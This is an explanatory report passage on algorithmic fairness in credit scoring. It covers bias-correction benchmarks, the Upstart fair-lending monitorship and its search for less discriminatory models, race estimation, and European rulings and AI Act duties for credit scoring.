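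Cavus and Yardimci found that the corrections don't reliably narrow the gap between groups in how much refused applicants would have to change to be approved. Reweighing moved most approval ratios closer to 1, but it raised the average gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121, with change measured on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the largest possible change in every variable). Resampling the groups to equal size raised the gap to 0.0125. They suspect that reweighing moves the cutoff into regions with few past borrowers from the disadvantaged group, but they did not test this.

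A third method, which duplicates or drops borrowers close to the cutoff, did better, more than halving the average gap in how far past the cutoff the suggested changes took people. But it sometimes overcorrected. On the income data, members of the disadvantaged group who deserved a favourable result got one up to 1.77 times as often as their counterparts in the other group.

The method used to find advice for refused applicants affected the gap between groups more than the type of model did. One method tells a refused applicant to resemble the most similar person whom the model approved. If the records include few people from the applicant's group, that person may still be very different from the applicant. A method that builds a new profile instead left almost no gap between groups, which suggests that a lender could reduce the gap without changing its scoring model.

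In German Credit, Cavus and Yardimci had only 14 refused applicants from the disadvantaged group, which they defined using the faulty sex field. They also counted any gap that favoured the disadvantaged group as zero, so random noise produces an apparent burden even if the true gap is zero, especially in small samples.

On the Taiwan data, Cavus and Yardimci report that women got the favourable prediction 0.57 times as often as men under logistic regression, whereas Hurlin and colleagues found no significant difference for that model. The public file codes a default as 1, and Hurlin and colleagues reversed the coding so that 1 meant repayment. If Cavus and Yardimci kept the original coding, their ratio compares predicted defaults, and the model predicted default less often for women than for men.

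### From benchmarks to real lenders

Some findings probably carry over to a lender's own data. Deleting a single proxy may achieve little there too, and methods that change approvals a lot are likely to cost more than those that change them a little. The exact percentages carry over much less well because they depend on the lender's margins, losses, cutoff and applicants.

Rankings of models and methods may not hold on other data either. In the bank fraud data, the best models on the basic version were not always the best when the planted bias changed over time. Jesus and colleagues warn against using models trained on their data to detect real fraud, since fraudsters adapt. Borrowers' behaviour also changes, for example in a recession, and German Credit covers only three years, half a century ago.

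A method that works on a benchmark can also be unusable in a bank. Reject-option adjustment requires each applicant's group and treats two people with the same score differently because of it, which is disparate treatment under US law. Reweighing requires the group only for past borrowers, but US lenders generally lack that information outside mortgages. The prejudice remover requires a new scoring model, which may need a regulator's approval. Kozodoi and colleagues call post-processing the easiest kind to deploy, but they compared methods on profit and disparity, not on whether a lender could lawfully use them.

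## Upstart and the search for a less discriminatory model

Between 2020 and 2024, Upstart, an online lender in California, let outsiders use its data to look for a less discriminatory model. They probably found one, but they and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy a lender has to give up for a fairer model. Studies on public benchmark datasets can't show how a lender would respond to such a finding.

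### Education data and the first no-action letter

Upstart launched its platform in 2014, aiming to help people with short credit histories borrow. It scores applicants on their education and employment as well as standard credit records, and partner banks make the loans. Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored the company, describes the process in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second of its four reports. A machine learning model predicts how likely an applicant is to default, or to repay early, which reduces the interest investors earn. A pricing engine converts the prediction into an annual percentage rate (APR), which combines interest and fees. Upstart refuses applicants whose APR is above the maximum at every bank that would otherwise accept them. An applicant whose risk is overestimated is therefore offered a higher APR or, if the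 error is large enough, refused a loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2017) issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, stating that it had no present intention of acting against the company's model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The letter lasted three years, and the agency kept the right to investigate. In return, Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional variables and no machine learning.

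The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published the main results in 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants and set APRs 16% lower on average. It approved people with credit scores between 620 and 660 about twice as often. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested.

These figures came from Upstart's own simulations, which the agency did not repeat. They combine the effects of the new data and of machine learning, so they don't show what education data contributed. Similar gains for every group also don't mean that gaps narrowed. For example, if the traditional model approved 40% of White and 28% of Black applicants, and approvals rose by 23% for White and 29% for Black applicants, the rates would be 49.2% and 36.1%. The gap would grow from 12 to 13.1 percentage points, although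 the approval ratio would improve from 0.70 to 0.73. If the gains were reversed, the gap would be 17.2 points and the ratio 0.67. The agency did not publish which groups had the larger gains.

### A test with three universities

For its report *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested how much an applicant's university affected quotes from Upstart. In February 2020, its staff used Upstart's website to request quotes for refinancing $30,000 of student loans. They described the same 24-year-old analyst in New York each time, with a salary of $50,000 and $5,000 in savings, and changed only the university.

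| University | APR | Upfront fee | Total paid over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,287 |
| New Mexico State (59% Latino) | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard (historically Black) | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would pay about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate. The difference is slightly larger in practice because Upstart took the fee out of the loan, which left the Howard graduate with $729 less to pay off the old debts.

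Upstart disputed the test, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of the four reports. The staff had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months using one real person's credit report. Upstart said that its model and the credit report had both changed in that time, causing about half of the price differences. It also said that the Howard quote was better than about half of the 26. The Student Borrower Protection Center replied that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period.

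Upstart then told a group of US senators that it grouped universities by average admission test score rather than using the university itself. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), of the Student Borrower Protection Center, recreated the groups from federal data, which included scores for 53 historically Black colleges. Howard was the only one in the top half at the time of the test. If lower groups got worse prices, graduates of most other historically Black colleges would have got worse quotes than Howard graduates.

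The test can't show whether the grouping predicted repayment, or how many real applicants it affected. Answering those questions required access to the model. In December 2020, Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020) ran for two years from the first regular report. Sentrana, a machine learning company, and Bernard Siskin, a statistician at the consultancy BLDS, did the technical work with Relman Colfax. A second no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, issued in November 2020, also required Upstart to research less discriminatory models.

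Before the monitor began testing, Upstart stopped using admission test scores in its model and grouped universities by their graduates' earnings. It also adjusted those earnings for minority-serving institutions, which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. Suppose graduates earn $40,000 on average at these institutions and $50,000 elsewhere. A minority-serving institution whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a university outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000. Howard, where 89% of students are Black, would qualify for the adjustment. New Mexico State would not, although its graduate had also received a worse quote than NYU's.

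### Estimating race from name and address

Upstart could not ask applicants about their race, so the monitor had to estimate it. A common method, which the CFPB also uses, is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each racial group, then updates these shares based on where the applicant lives.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, ignoring other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 20 of every million Black Americans and 5 of every million White Americans. Multiplying the surname shares by these rates gives 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 8/(8 + 3), or 73%. An analyst can then count the applicant as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a White one, or assign applicants to a single group when their probability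 of belonging to it is above some threshold.

The monitor compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with non-Hispanic White applicants, women with men, and people aged 62 or over with younger people, using the approval rate of each group. It left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable. It did not adjust for creditworthiness, because a measure of creditworthiness may itself have a less discriminatory substitute. An approval ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for alternatives. The usual threshold is 0.80, which is less strict.

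In early 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only Black applicants' rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's. The monitor found the same in early 2022, when Hispanic applicants' approval rate was also lower. It kept the exact ratios confidential. These results don't contradict the CFPB's report of no disparities that needed further analysis, because Upstart had compared its model with a traditional one, while the monitor compared groups of applicants with each other.

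Some groups also had higher APRs, but the differences were too small to count as disparities under the monitor's rules. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) simplified this to a finding of no pricing disparities. The monitor also found no evidence that any single variable was a proxy for race, national origin or sex, but it could not test combinations of variables, which a machine learning model creates in large numbers.

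Errors in estimated race can bias the approval ratio in either direction. Random errors shrink the measured gap, but errors in this method depend on where people live. Suppose that of 1,000 Black applicants, 700 live in mostly Black areas and have a 50% approval rate, while 300 live elsewhere and have a 70% rate. Lenders approve 75% of 9,000 White applicants. The true ratio is 0.56/0.75, or about 0.75. If the method labels the 300 as White, the measured ratio falls to 0.67. An alternative model could also improve the measured ratio by approving more White people who live in mostly Black areas, without approving any more Black applicants.

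### How a search runs

In searching for a less discriminatory model, a lender first decides how much accuracy it will give up. Some lenders accept a drop of up to 5% in their usual accuracy measure, because they wouldn't rebuild a model that lost that much between development and later data.

The lender's analysts then train many candidate models. They can drop variables, change how much weight past borrowers get, vary training settings such as the number and depth of the trees, or add a penalty for group differences, as in the benchmark studies. They measure each candidate's accuracy and approval ratios, discard the ones that lose too much accuracy, and test the best of the rest on data not used in the search.

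The lender from the opening example has 1,000 applicants in each group. Its model has an AUC of 0.800, and the lender will accept a loss in AUC of up to 0.005. Each candidate model approves 1,360 people in total, so the lender can't improve the ratio just by lending to more people.

| | AUC | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approval ratio | Ratio on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.800 | 800 | 560 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
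| Two variables dropped | 0.798 | 764 | 596 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Shallower trees | 0.797 | 756 | 604 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Fairness penalty | 0.788 | 723 | 637 | 0.88 | not tested |

The model with the fairness penalty has the best ratio but loses too much accuracy. The model with shallower trees looks better than the one without the two variables at first, but most of its gain disappears when the analysts test it on fresh data. The lender should choose the model without the two variables, after checking that it doesn't create a new gap for another group, such as women or older people.

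Fresh data matter because picking the best of many candidate models favours lucky ones. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true ratio of 0.70, and chance moves each measured ratio by about 0.02 in either direction. If these errors are independent, the best candidate will have a measured ratio of about 0.75 on average, although none of them is an improvement.

### The alternative that Upstart did not adopt

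The monitor's search mostly combined two of these methods. Relman Colfax's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes how its team tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and different training settings to reduce group differences in predicted default. The team measured accuracy with Upstart's confidential measure, which covers both default and early repayment and is higher when the error is larger. They discarded most candidate models and reported on two.

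| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Number of accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor considered an alternative model accurate enough if its error fell within the range where the current model's error would probably fall. It set that range at 10 points either way, which included Model 2 but not Model 4. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that Upstart use the same procedure for future updates.

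Upstart rejected this rule, and the two sides' arguments depend on what they measure. Suppose a lender tests its current model and an alternative on the same five portions of data:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's error | 480 | 500 | 520 | 490 | 510 | 500 |
| Alternative's error | 484 | 506 | 525 | 493 | 517 | 505 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

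The current model's error varies a lot between portions, so its average has a margin of about 7 points either way. The alternative's average of 505 is within that range, so it passes the monitor's test. Upstart instead compares the two models on each portion. The alternative is worse on every one, by an average of 5 points with a margin of only about 0.7, so it fails Upstart's test.

Upstart has the better statistical argument. Some portions of the data are harder for both models to predict, and that shared difficulty is not evidence of which model is better. The monitor's range also shrinks as the lender runs more tests, although the consequences of an error stay the same. With the 15 or more comparisons that Upstart uses, the range would be about 5 points, which Model 2 would barely meet.

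The monitor's better argument is that a real difference can be too small to matter. Its team trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on data from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five portions. However, the team had chosen which variables to drop using data that included the later loans, which may have favoured the alternative. In a separate test of predicting default alone, Model 2 did as well as Upstart's model.

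The estimate of lost profit is also somewhat too high, because it assumes that Upstart's model predicts every loan correctly. Upstart's model and both alternatives overpredicted default. The data contain no repayment records for people Upstart refused, so the estimate cannot count the benefit of a model that correctly approved more of them.

Model 2 would have increased Upstart's fee income but reduced investors' profits. Upstart argued that it can't accept the losses a traditional bank might, because it depends on those investors, who care a great deal about accuracy. It normally updates its model only if the error falls by at least 1 point, so a 4.8-point increase in error is not trivial by its own standards.

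The law did not settle the question. Under the official commentary on US credit rules, before the CFPB rewrote it in 2026, the test was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Courts have used several versions of this test, including whether the alternative is "equally effective". The monitor knew of no case about alternatives to a credit model like Upstart's, and acknowledged that a court could side with the company.

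By the time of Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. It had also developed its own search method, based on adversarial debiasing. Because of operating costs, Upstart said, it planned to use the method to reduce disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not check how well the method worked. Upstart also proposed offering lower rates to disadvantaged groups, identified by neighbourhood, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the plan. In *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company told National Mortgage News that lower approval rates for Black applicants are an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity.

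The monitor warned that lenders would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model under Upstart's standard. Developers tune the current model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse. That is a good argument for tolerating a somewhat worse result, but it doesn't establish how much worse is acceptable.

### Do fairer models usually exist?

Emily Black and co-authors argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that a similarly accurate but less discriminatory model usually exists. For most prediction tasks, many models are about equally accurate, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Credit files contain many overlapping variables, so a model can get much the same information from card balances, recent applications or the number of accounts. Two models might each misjudge 100 of 1,000 borrowers, but not the same 100. If one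 wrongly refuses 40 reliable members of group B and the other refuses 20, the lender can choose the second without losing accuracy.

A developer who stops at the first good model therefore causes an avoidable disparity. Black and co-authors conclude that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before they use one, and that a company defending a disparity should have to show that it did so. Claimants can't easily search for themselves because they lack the lender's data. The monitor, however, found that fairer models often perform somewhat worse. The two views are compatible if "equally accurate" allows for small differences, but Upstart disputed that allowance.

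A search that finds no less discriminatory model doesn't rule one out. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), by Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun, presents a method that can prove that none exists among linear models, such as logistic regression. The user sets limits on the model's error rates, and an optimisation program looks for the model with the smallest gap between groups within those limits.

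The program can give a proof because it rules out whole sets of models at once. Suppose a scorecard gives each of ten variables a whole number of points from −5 to 5. There are 11¹⁰ possible scorecards, or about 26 billion. The program might calculate that every scorecard giving income at least 3 points either breaks the error limits or has a gap of at least 12 percentage points. If the lender's current scorecard has a gap of 10 percentage points, the program can skip all of them. It continues until it finds a scorecard with a smaller gap or rules out every one.

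A regulator could use such a proof to clear a lender, or a claimant could use a fairer model from the search as evidence. However, the proof holds only for the chosen variables, error limits, dataset and model type. It wouldn't show whether a fairer tree-based model exists, or whether the fairer scorecard would stay fairer with new applicants.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas show that a less discriminatory model almost always exists in hindsight. Once a lender knows who repaid, it can look for a defaulter in group A whom the model approved and a repayer in group B whom it refused. A rule that reverses only those two decisions is more accurate and fairer on past data, but useless for new applicants. They therefore argue that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model will work, and that the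 legal test has to depend on what is reasonable.

Laufer and co-authors also show that the groups' repayment rates limit which combinations of accuracy and approval ratio are possible. In the opening example, even a perfect model would have a ratio of only 0.89 (800 approvals in B against 900 in A), which would trigger a search under the monitor's 0.90 rule. Any model with a higher ratio would make mistakes. In the worst case, no known method can find the best model in a reasonable time, but they found that simple searches that take little compute often work well in practice.

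A fairer model can still leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender switches to a model that approves 690 members of A, 110 fewer than before, and 552 of B, eight fewer than before. The approval ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.80, and the lender's profit hardly changes if the people it now refuses were close to its break-even point. A lender can avoid this outcome by also requiring approvals in the disadvantaged group to rise, though some of the extra borrowers may still be harmed by defaulting, as in the studies of fair cutoffs.

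### Using race to choose a model

A lender that compares approval ratios by race and then picks a fairer model has taken race into account. Applicants who are denied loans under the new model but would have been approved under the old one could claim disparate treatment, and good intentions are not a defence, as Relman Colfax pointed out in its first report. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

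Supporters of these searches reply that the new model doesn't use race and applies the same formula to everyone. They add that nobody has a right to the old model, particularly if it was one of many equally accurate ones. The Court in *Ricci* accepted that, before anyone takes a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to all groups. Choosing a model for future applicants is more like designing a test than throwing out its results. The reply is weaker when the fairer model is clearly less accurate, because the lender is then giving up accuracy for the sake of the racial result.

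How the lender uses race also matters. A lender that drops variables needs data on race only to compare finished models, while a fairness penalty uses each past borrower's race during training. Upstart's adjustment for minority-serving institutions goes further because an applicant's score depends partly on the racial make-up of their university. Two graduates whose universities have the same average earnings can get different scores because one university is mostly Black.

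The 2026 changes to the credit rules make this distinction more important. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a lawsuit against the changes, the rules still forbid neutral criteria that work as proxies and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. Upstart's adjustment seems closer to that description than dropping a variable does, because it uses a university's racial make-up to change how the model treats its graduates.

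## Credit scoring under European law: Finland, SCHUFA and the AI Act

European law limits both what goes into a credit score and how companies can use it. The leading decision on inputs comes from Finland. In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company first told him it didn't have to give reasons, then said it had relied on a statistical score.

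The man had no payment defaults on record, and Svea Ekonomi had not asked about his income. His score depended on his sex, first language, age and place of residence. The scoring system gave fewer points to groups in which a higher share of people had poor credit records. The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In March 2018 the tribunal banned the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if the company broke the ban. The table combines accounts of the tribunal's reasoning from *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) and from Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2020).

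| Trait | Who got fewer points | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men | Lenders may never use it |
| First language | Finnish speakers, compared with Swedish speakers | Unacceptable, because it sorts people along ethnic lines |
| Age | Younger applicants | Acceptable mainly when assessing young people |
| Place of residence | People in rural areas | The lender had not shown that it reveals anything about one resident's ability to pay |

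The tribunal accepted that lenders may assess creditworthiness, but held that this means looking at the applicant's own credit behaviour, income and assets. A lender can't base its decision solely on how other people behaved.

That distinction is harder to apply than it sounds, because any scoring model, even one that uses only income and missed payments, judges an applicant by how similar people repaid. The difference is whether the similarity lies in something the applicant did, such as missing a payment, or in a characteristic such as first language.

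Svea Ekonomi's country manager objected that no outside body should define a lender's credit criteria. The company also told the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset that lenders very commonly used this kind of scoring. The ombudsman agreed that the practice was not exceptional, according to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. The company said it would appeal but never did.

### Accurate averages and unlawful scores

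Men in Finland defaulted more often than women, so the score may have reflected a real difference. It could still have amplified that difference, because it used the records of whole groups to judge a man whose own record was clean. Suppose 12% of men and 4% of women have a default on record, but among people with clean records, 3% of men and 2% of women default in the following year. A score based on the share of each sex with a past default would treat men as three times as risky as women, although men with clean records, like this applicant, are 1.5 times as risky as women with clean records.

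According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, the tribunal classed the practice as direct discrimination, so its ruling did not depend on any such exaggeration. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another because of a protected characteristic, and a true difference between the groups' average risks usually does not justify it. The comparison is with the same applicant with a different sex or language, as in the experiments that gave language models identical applications. The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to insurance in 2011, when it ruled that insurers could not charge men and women different premiums, even if the statistics supported the difference.

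Indirect discrimination, which is close to the US idea of disparate impact, occurs when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A lender can defend such a practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, so its legal position depends heavily on whether its scoring model discriminates directly or indirectly. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that in the United Kingdom, whose law developed alongside the EU's, direct discrimination requires no bad intention and generally cannot be justified. It also covers "exact" proxies, such as pregnancy for being female, so a lender can break the law even if its model does not use sex as an input.

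Few variables in a credit file correspond exactly to a protected characteristic. Even the model that Kelley and colleagues trained to guess borrowers' sex made too many errors to count as an exact match, so a lender using it would probably face only a claim of indirect discrimination. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2023) argues that this makes existing doctrine a poor fit for algorithmic lending, because cases like pregnancy, which courts have treated as rare and hard, will become routine.

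The protected traits also vary. EU directives on equal treatment in services cover race and sex. *The Latest Equality and Anti Discrimination Legal Developments Implications for Credit Scoring* (Andreeva, 2023) lists a 2008 plan to add religion, disability, age and sexual orientation as still a proposal. Finland's own law already covered age and language. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive narrows the gap for consumer loans by barring discrimination on any ground named in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, although lenders can still justify different terms by objective criteria.

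Compliance has been slow even in Finland. In 2020 FIN-FSA reminded all banks that they are responsible for the legality of scores they buy from other companies. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) found that some lenders had still not checked their scoring criteria against equality law, eight years after the tribunal's decision. All the lenders it reviewed now use a national register of people's incomes and loans, so they have the individual information that Svea Ekonomi did not ask for.

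### When producing a score counts as a decision

A lender that buys credit scores may not know how the seller calculated them, and the seller can say that the lender made the decision. In a German case, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ because of negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but called the inputs and their weights a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The data-protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) for guidance.

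The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The CJEU held in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that producing the score is such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

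The judges also noted that the opposite ruling would have left a gap. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring, because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the bank could not have explained it, because it didn't have the information.

Automated scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. In all three cases, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a human look at the case. A law that authorises scoring must also require sound statistical methods and measures to prevent discriminatory effects.

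The judgment gives no figure for how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision under Article 22. In the US mortgage data, lenders refused only about 50% to 60% of the applicants whom the software had flagged for refusal. A European score that banks overrode that often might not qualify. The ruling probably matters most for small retail loans, the main case in which the ECB's banks let models decide without staff.

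German law already required credit scores to use a scientifically recognised method and barred scores based only on address data. But it regulated the use of scores, not their creation, so the Wiesbaden court doubted that it met the GDPR's conditions. *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023), by the law firm Heuking, noted that the CJEU left that question to the German court. In February 2024 the German government proposed a replacement that would have kept names, addresses and payments through bank accounts out of scores, but parliament's term ended before it passed the bill. The proposal would have removed some likely proxies for ethnic origin, but also the bank records that FinRegLab expects to help people with little credit history.

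### What a refused applicant can ask for

The next case was about what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

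An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but CK could not get the ruling enforced. A court in Vienna then appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. It also included other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

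In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person refused after an automated credit assessment has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of a model does not excuse the company. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

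Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than a 14.3% chance of default, and an applicant has a 16% chance. In the logistic regression from the opening section, a missed payment doubles the odds of default. Without the missed payment, the applicant's odds would fall from 0.19 to 0.095, or an 8.7% chance, so the lender could say: "We would have approved you if you had not missed a payment last year." The same method applied to Svea Ekonomi's score would have produced "We would have approved you if you were a woman", which is close to an admission of direct discrimination.

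This kind of explanation is less useful for detecting discrimination through proxies. An applicant who learns that a longer credit history would have changed the result can't tell whether the model gives that variable too much weight, or whether the excess weight disadvantages one group. Detecting indirect discrimination requires data on many applicants.

The CJEU ruled that a company can't withhold information from an applicant simply by calling it a trade secret. The company must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant can see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU held that a country can't settle the balance in advance. Regulators could therefore see the weights in a scoring model even if applicants never do.

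Lawmakers have since added duties that don't depend on Article 22. Under Consumer Credit Directive rules that took effect in November 2026, a borrower whose assessment involved automated processing can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review. Finland's version also requires lenders to promptly notify applicants of a refusal and, as a rule, to give written reasons on request, much as US lenders already must.

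### Creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties that companies must meet before they use a system, whereas the rules above mostly apply once someone complains. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud.

Fraud-detection models can also lead lenders to refuse honest people an account or a loan, but the AI Act exempts them from its high-risk duties. The most accurate fraud models that Jesus and colleagues trained flagged honest applicants over 50 far more often than honest younger ones. Equality and data-protection law still apply to such models.

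For credit scoring, the duties fall on the company that develops the system (the provider) and the lender that uses it (the deployer). A bank that builds its own model is both.

The AI Act requires providers of credit scoring systems to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Lenders will struggle to show that their data are representative, because they see repayment only for applicants they approved.

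The human oversight duty requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid trusting its output by habit, and override it. The lender must assign competent staff to oversee it. Oversight does not necessarily narrow disparities, as overrides by US mortgage underwriters showed.

Lenders must also carry out an impact assessment before they first use a credit-scoring system. The assessment must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what the lenders will do if that harm occurs. Lenders then report the results to a regulator. Most private companies that use high-risk AI don't have this duty.

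These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply, and in setting up national authorities. The amendment also simplifies the impact assessment, which can now refer to or reuse parts of the assessment that data-protection law requires.

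The delay could last longer for models already in use. A system lawfully on the market before the new date doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements until its provider significantly changes its design. This gives lenders a reason to keep an old scorecard, because replacing it in 2028, even with a fairer one, would subject them to all the duties they might otherwise avoid. The preamble leaves unclear whether refitting the same model to newer loans counts as a significant change.

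### Collecting data on race to test for bias

A lender can't measure a racial gap in approvals without some information about applicants' race. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other sensitive traits. Sex and age are not on the list, so a lender can test for gaps between women and men under ordinary data-protection rules. This is one reason European evidence on credit covers sex and age far better than ethnicity, which Alcarva had to guess.

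The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to companies that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI. A bank that buys its scoring model can therefore use sensitive data to test the model for bias against its own applicants. It can do so before the high-risk duties take effect in December 2027.

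To use this permission, the company must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access and reuse, replace names with codes or use similar protections, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The amendment does not require banks that only use a system to run such tests.

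Campaigners worry about collecting the data at all. A file that links ethnicity to income and debts could leak, or future managers or governments could use it for another purpose, and people who have faced discrimination have good reason not to hand over the information. In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection bodies recommended allowing the processing only where strictly necessary, within a clearly limited scope and with strong safeguards.

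The argument for collecting ethnicity data is that not collecting it doesn't protect anyone from a biased model. Without the data, neither a lender nor a regulator inspecting its model can tell whether the model amplifies a real gap in repayment. Guessing ethnicity from names and addresses also creates a sensitive file, and a less accurate one.

A lender may not need data from every applicant, however. Suppose 5% of applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and the lender approves 75% of them and 80% of everyone else. The lender would need to know the ethnicity of about 12,000 applicants, around 600 of them from the minority, to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. A large bank could ask a random sample, although the result would be unreliable if many people declined to answer. A small lender might have to ask almost everyone for years.

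Two of the conditions could make testing less useful. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would rule out an outside review like Upstart's. Having to delete the data after correcting a bias would make it harder to check later whether the gap had come back, unless the lender collected the data again.

### No number for an unlawful gap

The AI Act and European discrimination law set no figure that separates a lawful disparity from an unlawful one. The Act requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination but sets no minimum size for a disparity. Indirect discrimination requires a "particular disadvantage", which has no fixed size either. Europe has no counterpart to the American 0.80 rule of thumb for approval ratios.

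In the opening example, where the approval ratio is 0.70, a court would ask whether the lender's variables are relevant to repayment, whether its model is reasonably accurate, and whether it could have protected its loans with less harm to group B. Sargeant and Magnusson note that the less harmful option may be a fairer algorithm or no algorithm at all.

A fixed threshold for gaps between groups would be easier to enforce, but it would flag some lenders whose gap matches a real difference in repayment and clear others that treat a group badly but approve nearly everyone. Sargeant and Magnusson therefore reject numerical cutoffs and propose comparing errors. Among people with the same legitimate characteristics, such as income and debts, a model's estimates should be equally accurate in every group.

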